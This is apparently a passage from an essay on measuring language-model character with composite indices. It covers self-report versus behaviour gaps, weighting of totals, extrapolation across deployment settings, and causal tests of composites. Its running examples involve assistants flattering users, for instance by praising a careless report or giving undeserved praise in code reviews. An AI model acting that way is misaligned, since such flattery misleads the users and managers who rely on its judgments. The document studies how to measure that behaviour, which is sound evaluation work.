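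Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items make their purpose too obvious. Models could usually tell which quality a questionnaire item measured, but hardly ever which one a prepared reply expressed. The researchers rewrote the Big Five items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps conversations going. The five traits then explained 24 per cent of the variance in the answers, down from 49 per cent, and agreement between questionnaires and replies rose. The evidence for values was weaker. The method is also limited because a model may assign a fairly high probability to a prepared reply and still never write anything like it.

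In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour scores, instead of their correlation. In each task, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explains the choice in about 50 words. After three rounds of testing on up to 94 people, they kept 11 tasks in which people's behaviour correlated with their own questionnaire scores, at .21 to .54. They then gave the tasks to 14 models, had GPT-5.4 score the responses from 1 to 5, and adjusted the scores to match the human distribution. The distance is the average squared difference between a model's questionnaire and behaviour scores across the Big Five.

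The human gap was .445. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap, up to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that mostly scored near the midpoint on both measures, had the smallest gap, at .189.

As Yang and colleagues recognise, a small gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour isn't necessarily a sign of consistency. A large gap doesn't rule out prediction either. Suppose three models rate their agreeableness at 4, 4.5 and 5 and behave at 2, 2.5 and 3. Each self-report is two points above the behaviour, so anyone who subtracts two can predict the behaviour exactly. If all the models instead score about 3 on both measures, the gap is close to zero, but the self-reports may predict nothing.

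Correlating the 14 models' published scores brings the study closer to Contreras's. The correlations between questionnaire and behaviour are .45 for conscientiousness, .08 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. They average about −.03, and with so few models, none differs significantly from zero.

Yang and colleagues also reduced the gap by having models list their own traits, identify which were relevant and plan a consistent response before deciding. The average gap fell by 21 per cent in 13 models. Like the sycophancy result, this suggests that self-descriptions affect behaviour most when they are in the model's context.

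### What a total throws away

An index can predict badly even if its components predict well. Suppose that kindness and deference are uncorrelated across models, and that users' trust in a model after a month correlates .5 with its kindness and −.3 with its deference. With the best weights, the two components together predict trust at

R = √(.5² + (−.3)²) = √.34 ≈ .58

If a builder standardises both scores, adds them with equal weights and calls the total "agreeableness", the correlation is

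r = (.5 − .3) / √2 ≈ .14

The components explain 34 per cent of the differences in trust, and their sum explains 2 per cent.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the sign given to deference, not from the equal weights. If the builder subtracts deference from kindness with equal weights, the correlation is (.5 + .3)/√2 ≈ .57. The resulting score is no longer an index of agreeableness as most people understand the word, but it predicts trust almost as well as a score with the best weights.

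In practice the builder has to estimate the best weights, and with few models the estimates are poor. If scores are normally distributed, an index with weights estimated from 25 models would correlate with trust in new models at about .55 on average, and one with weights estimated from ten models at about .47. The simple difference would correlate at .57, if the builder knows the signs of the weights in advance. Estimating even the signs is risky with ten models, because a true correlation of −.3 would come out positive about one time in five.

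Adding components makes the problem worse. If k components are unrelated to an outcome, a regression on n models will still appear to explain, on average, k/(n − 1) of the variance. With the five scales and 25 models in Contreras's study, that is 21 per cent, or a multiple correlation of about .46. A builder should therefore test estimated weights on models that were not used to estimate them.

Zhu used benchmark scores for 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks were "economic" ones, which imitate professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks and tested the predictions on configurations left out of the estimation. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks uncertain weights towards zero, a simple average explained 77.1 per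 cent of the variance and three factors with estimated weights explained 80.8 per cent. The simple average did better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression.

A simple average did well because the benchmarks correlated so strongly, at .79 on average. Components of character may correlate much less. In Contreras's data, self-reported guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four scales. The choice between a total and its components therefore depends on both the components and the number of models. A total with fixed weights is a sensible default if the components correlate strongly, or if the builder has good reason to expect them all to affect the outcome in the same direction. Otherwise a company should look at the components separately, even if it has too few models to combine them well.

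A total can also stay nearly the same while individual items change. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions across 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, but individual items typically moved by nearly seven points, some up and some down. A company that depends on the kind of task that got worse could not have learned of the decline from the average.

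### What justifies extrapolation

Direct sampling covers only the situations in the sample, and most users of an index want to predict behavior in other situations too. Reynolds starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

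The 200 support chats raise a more ordinary version of the puzzle. They are consistent with both "this model flatters users about 12 per cent of the time" and "this model flatters users about 12 per cent of the time in support chats". Only the first description applies to coding agents. Another 2,000 support chats would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not favour either description.

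Reynolds recommends recording five things about both the sample and the target to show how they differ. The company's record might look like this.

| | Sample | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model with the support prompt | The same model with coding tools |
| Cases | Random support chats | Programmers' requests |
| Conditions | Short chats | Long sessions with many steps |
| Outcome | Share of chats with flattery | Share of code reviews with undeserved praise |
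| Period | Last month | The next six months |

Every row differs, so the company needs evidence that the differences don't matter, or an estimate of how much they do. It could change one row at a time while giving the model the same faulty work to assess. Or it could measure flattery in both settings for 20 or more models and see how well the scores in one setting predict the scores in the other. That would justify a rough prediction for another model of the same kind.

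Sampling the target directly is often the easiest solution. If people read 50 randomly chosen code reviews and find undeserved praise in 11, the estimate is 22 per cent, with an interval from about 10.5 to 33.5 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, but it requires no assumption about how flattery in chats relates to flattery in code reviews. Reynolds calls this replacement because the new sample replaces the extrapolation without confirming it.

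Internal consistency can't replace such evidence, as Contreras's scales show, and neither can factor analysis. In Zhu's data, a standard test found only one factor among the twelve benchmarks. The second factor's eigenvalue (a measure of how much variance it accounts for) was .91, and it would have needed to exceed 1.57 to stand out from random data. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Yet under ridge regression, three factors predicted the economic scores better than the simple average did, reducing the mean squared error by .037 (interval .019 to .055). They also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average.

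Zhu explains that the structural test detects a factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variance, while a small amount of extra information can improve a prediction. Merging an index's components because a factor analysis found one dimension could therefore discard useful information. Zhu recommends running both tests and saying which one a claim of validity rests on. But Zhu's predictive test used only one leaderboard, and its predictors included other economic benchmarks, so it does not show that any of the scores predict how well a model does paid work.

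Extrapolation is especially risky when it combines separate studies. Suppose one study shows that the company's index predicts flattery in draft replies, with Model A at 5 per cent and Model B at 20 per cent. Another shows that human reviewers remove 80 per cent of the flattery in the two models' drafts. It would be risky to infer from these results that customers will see flattery in 1 per cent of A's replies and 4 per cent of B's.

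| | Flattery in drafts | Share removed by reviewers | Flattery customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Model B | 20% | 95% | 1% |

If the models write equal numbers of drafts, the overall removal rate in this table is also 80 per cent. But A's flattery is subtle and B's is obvious, so the ranking reverses after review. Both studies were accurate, but neither tested the mistaken assumption that review works equally well on both models' drafts.

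Reynolds gives a real example from legal research, where some vendors advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products retrieved text from trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, tools from both companies hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries. The vendors had inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of the source. To avoid a similar mistake, the company should sample the replies customers receive rather than infer what they will see from an index of drafts.

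## Can a composite cause or explain behaviour?

Suppose an assistant praises a bookkeeper's careless report, and a manager asks why. If undeserved praise is one component of the sycophancy index, answering that the assistant scores high on sycophancy is partly circular, because the score already includes the kind of behaviour it is supposed to explain. An explanation needs a cause distinct from that behaviour. The score may still predict more flattery, since a prediction only needs the pattern to continue.

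Research on people has the same problem, as Mõttus (2016) notes in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*. Extraversion correlates with happiness, but a common way of measuring extraversion includes positive emotions. Less obviously, one openness item asks whether people often try foreign foods, so it isn't surprising that openness correlates slightly with unusual diets. Mõttus suggests removing such items before relating a trait to an outcome. The company could likewise drop undeserved praise from the sycophancy index and check whether the remaining components, such as agreeing with false claims, still predict undeserved praise.

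This removes the circularity, but it doesn't make the remaining score a cause. Edwards calls scores inert by the time anyone analyses them, because they are traces of something that has already happened. The assistant's answers to last month's test are not in its context when it reads the report, so they can't affect what it writes, though whatever in its training led to those answers might. The exception is a single long conversation, where earlier replies stay in context. Sandhan and colleagues found that models tend to imitate those replies.

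A composite of behaviours is less plausible as a cause of those behaviours than as a cause of their results, such as how many mistakes remain in a company's accounts. Even then, critics would attribute the results to the composite's components.

### The case for the components

Mõttus takes socioeconomic status as his example of a composite. People with low status are more likely to have diabetes. Poor education may leave them knowing less about managing their health, and low income may make a healthy life harder to afford. Unless status has some emergent property, he writes, it "owes its outcome correlations to these constituents", so it has no further effect of its own. He also cites evidence that raising family income, just one constituent, weakened the link between status and children's mental health.

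Sometimes only a few items are responsible for a scale's correlation with an outcome. Mõttus describes a study by Terracciano and colleagues in which an impulsiveness scale was linked to body mass index, but only because two of its items asked about overeating. In *Item-Level Analyses Should Become Standard* (2016), he reports a similar result from Estonian data. He fitted his models on one part of the sample and tested their predictions on another. Three items, two about overeating and one about giving up on self-improvement programmes, gave predictions that correlated .27 with body mass index. Predictions from all 30 narrower scales of the same questionnaire correlated .25, and removing the most predictive items from those scales lowered this to .18. The remaining items therefore still helped predict body mass index, but a few items accounted for much of the questionnaire's predictive accuracy.

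Mõttus accepts that such findings can be trivial, since it is unsurprising that people who say they overeat tend to weigh more. Item-level analysis can show that a broad trait is the wrong explanation even if it doesn't provide an interesting alternative.

### People on a train

*Composites Can Be Causal Too* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2016) argues that composites don't need emergent properties to be causes. The number of people on a train is a composite of the number of men and the number of women. It affects how long a passenger takes to find an empty seat, and once the total is known, the number of women gives no further information about that time. For the number of high heels on the train, however, the number of women matters even when the total is known. The same composite can therefore be a cause of one outcome and not of another.

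The total number of passengers explains the wait for a seat because a change in one constituent can offset a change in another. Ten fewer men and ten more women leave the wait unchanged. Men and women get equal weight because each person takes up one seat. A headcount would explain the wait less well on a train with many toddlers sitting on laps, since they don't take up seats.

A character index needs a similar reason. Equal weights suited the candour index when its four situations arose equally often and every lapse did the same harm. If each lapse puts one wrong entry in the accounts, only the total number of lapses matters, and the index is a cause of wrong entries in the same sense that the number of passengers is a cause of the wait.

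Mõttus would still prefer to speak of the constituents, even if they all had similar effects. He has a point, because individual passengers fill the seats and their total does not take up an extra one. But the total explains the wait better than a list of men and women does, because it leaves out a distinction that makes no difference to the wait. This is consistent with Edwards's objection that a whole and its parts cannot be cause and effect, since the passengers make up the total and the total affects the wait.

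### Testing the index against its components

Van Bork and colleagues base a test on the argument. A researcher regresses the outcome on the composite and any single items she suspects have their own effects. In their example, the outcome is body mass index and the predictors are total impulsiveness and the two eating items.

For the candour index, the outcome could be the number of wrong entries per 1,000 that auditors find at the end of the month. To test the component for admitting mistakes, the company would estimate

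Y = a + βC + δx₃ + e

Here Y is the number of wrong entries per 1,000, a is a constant, C is the equally weighted index, x₃ is the score for admitting mistakes, and e is everything else that affects Y. A one-point increase in any of the other three components changes Y by β/4. A one-point increase in x₃ changes Y by β/4 + δ, so δ is the effect of admitting mistakes beyond its share of the index. The table shows four invented results.

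| β | δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | A point on any component prevents the same number of wrong entries, so the index matters as a whole |
| 0 | −0.20 | Only admitting mistakes matters, and the index predicts errors because it includes that component |
| −0.20 | −0.10 | All four components help, but admitting mistakes helps three times as much as each of the others |
| −0.20 | +0.05 | The other three components help, and admitting mistakes makes no difference |

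The equation assumes that the other three components have equal effects. To check this, the company can add two of them as further predictors. It can't add the third as well, because the four scores together determine the index exactly. If none of the three components in the equation has an effect of its own, the fourth has none either.

The company has to fix the weights independently of the outcome, for instance by making them equal. If it chose the weights that best predict wrong entries, no component could add to the index's predictions in the same data, so the index would pass automatically. The outcome must also not be one of the items. If the company counted an unreported wrong entry both as a lapse in candour and as an error in the accounts, some of the correlation would hold by definition.

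The test also needs far more data than an ordinary correlation does. Suppose the four components are uncorrelated, and three of them correlate .2 with the outcome while the fourth correlates .4. The index then correlates .5 with the outcome, and with about 30 models the company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the 5 per cent level. It would need about 190 models to have the same chance of detecting that the fourth component has twice the effect of the others. So with 30 models, a δ that doesn't differ significantly from zero is very weak evidence that the index matters as a whole. The company should check whether the interval around δ excludes differences large enough to matter.

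Comparing models could also mistake an effect of capability for an effect of candour, because more capable models may be more candid and also make fewer mistakes. The company could instead write many system prompts for one model, each encouraging a different mix of the four behaviours, and randomly assign them to sets of accounts. Even then, a prompt that asks the assistant to admit mistakes may also make it check its work, so the company should measure the assistant's accuracy too.

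Testing every component increases the risk of a false alarm. Mõttus recommends stricter significance thresholds, checks on different parts of the sample and, above all, replication with new data. A component can also appear to have no effect because its score is mostly noise.

I have not checked whether anyone has published a test of this kind on a language model index. Zhu's comparison of a simple average with three factors is related, but it concerned how well benchmark scores predict one another, not what they cause.

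If a single latent trait lies behind the scores and is responsible for all their associations with an outcome, each item's association with that outcome should be proportional to its loading on the trait. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) proposes two formal tests of this. One estimates the loadings, which requires at least three items, and the other does not. On a popular five-item scale of life satisfaction, four items are associated with mortality, but "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" has practically no association with it. This counts against a single latent cause, even if the items correlate well enough to fit a one-factor model.

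### Many ways to gain ten points

If the candour index fails the test because its components have different effects, the effect of a ten-point rise in the index depends on which components changed and by how much.

Suppose an assistant scores 60 on all four components. Suppose also that each extra point for saying when it is unsure prevents 0.02 wrong entries per 1,000, each point for correcting users prevents 0.06, each point for admitting mistakes prevents 0.10, and points for honest criticism prevent none. Each of the following changes raises the index from 60 to 70.

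| Change | Wrong entries prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40 points on admitting mistakes | 4.0 |
| 40 points on correcting users | 2.4 |
| 10 points on every component | 1.8 |
| 40 points on honest criticism | 0 |

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, calls such alternatives versions of treatment. (He is the epidemiologist whose definition of flourishing Hilliard and colleagues borrowed.) A regression of wrong entries on the index still gives a number, and he works out what it means. Leaving out the adjustment for confounders, the difference between scores of 70 and 60 is

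Σₖ E(Yₖ) P(k | C = 70) − Σₖ E(Yₖ) P(k | C = 60)

Here k is a profile of component scores, E(Yₖ) is the average number of wrong entries there would be if assistants had that profile, and P(k | C = 70) is the share of assistants scoring 70 that have it. The formula describes an imaginary randomised trial with two groups. Each set of accounts gets an assistant whose profile is drawn at random, in one group from the profiles of assistants that score 70 and in the other from those of assistants that score 60. For the difference between the groups to be a causal effect, no variable left out of the adjustment may influence both the profile and the number of wrong entries.

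The result therefore depends on which profiles are common. Suppose all the assistants that score 60 have even profiles. If half of those that score 70 gained the extra ten points by admitting mistakes and half by honest criticism, the difference in score prevents two wrong entries per 1,000 on average. If developers later find honest criticism easier to train, and 90 per cent of the assistants at 70 gained the extra points that way, the difference prevents only 0.4 per 1,000, even though the index and the effect of each component have not changed.

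VanderWeele's main example is a social integration index that Chang and colleagues used in a study of 76,362 nurses. It adds up scores for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. The quarter of nurses with the highest totals developed coronary heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of the quarter with the lowest. But when the researchers examined the components, only religious attendance had a clear association. Nurses who went to services more than once a week had 0.82 times the rate of disease, and the estimates for the other components were all close to 1. A doctor who saw only the result for the total might advise a patient to make more friends, advice the study does not support. VanderWeele acknowledges that the association with religious attendance may not be causal either.

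Even a single component can cover several interventions. Religious services differ in content and in what attendees are expected to do, and community groups range from sports to card games. An assistant could likewise gain 40 points for admitting mistakes either by admitting to wrong dates or by admitting to wrong totals, and the two changes would affect the accounts quite differently. Publishing the profile narrows the range of possible interventions but does not reduce it to one.

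### Where the arrows go

Causal diagrams make these assumptions easier to see. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, draw a composite as a box with a double outline. The arrows from its items are also double-lined, because the items determine the composite exactly. Ordinary arrows represent causes that leave some of the variation unexplained.

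One example compares the effects of cognitive behavioural therapy and counselling on a quality-of-life index made from mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In the diagram, arrows run from the treatment to the five components and from the components to the index. No arrow runs directly from the treatment to the index, because a treatment can change the total only by changing at least one component. If the outcome were instead a latent variable such as depression, an arrow would run from the treatment to depression, and others from depression to the questionnaire items. If therapy then stopped people overeating but left their depression unchanged, the drop in their questionnaire score would be misleading.

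Franklin and colleagues cover composites only as outcomes. VanderWeele's diagrams include the other half, with arrows from the indicators to a later outcome. Together they suggest this picture for the candour index, where a double arrow means "determines by definition":

training → four behaviours → wrong entries

four behaviours ⇒ candour index

In a causal diagram, the index has no arrow of its own to wrong entries in the accounts. If it passes van Bork and colleagues' test, the company can replace the four arrows from the behaviours with a single arrow from the index that summarises them. Edwards would rightly insist on separating the behaviours from their scores, because a judge's scoring mistake changes the index without changing the accounts.

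The diagram also shows why an index is easier to use as an outcome than as a cause. If a developer randomly assigns copies of a model to two kinds of training and one group scores ten points higher, the training caused the difference in the index, whichever components changed. VanderWeele considers an average reasonable for this purpose if its users value the items equally. Franklin and colleagues add that, without random assignment, a researcher must address confounding for each component separately. Components may also affect one another. For example, training an assistant to admit mistakes might also make it say more often that it is unsure, and the total effect on the index would include both changes.

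To explain why the assistant praised the careless report, the manager has to look to the left of the behaviours in the diagram. If the system prompt tells the assistant to be encouraging, she can remove that instruction and have the assistant assess the same report many times. If it then praises the report less often, she has found a cause of the flattery, which she could not have learned from the sycophancy score.
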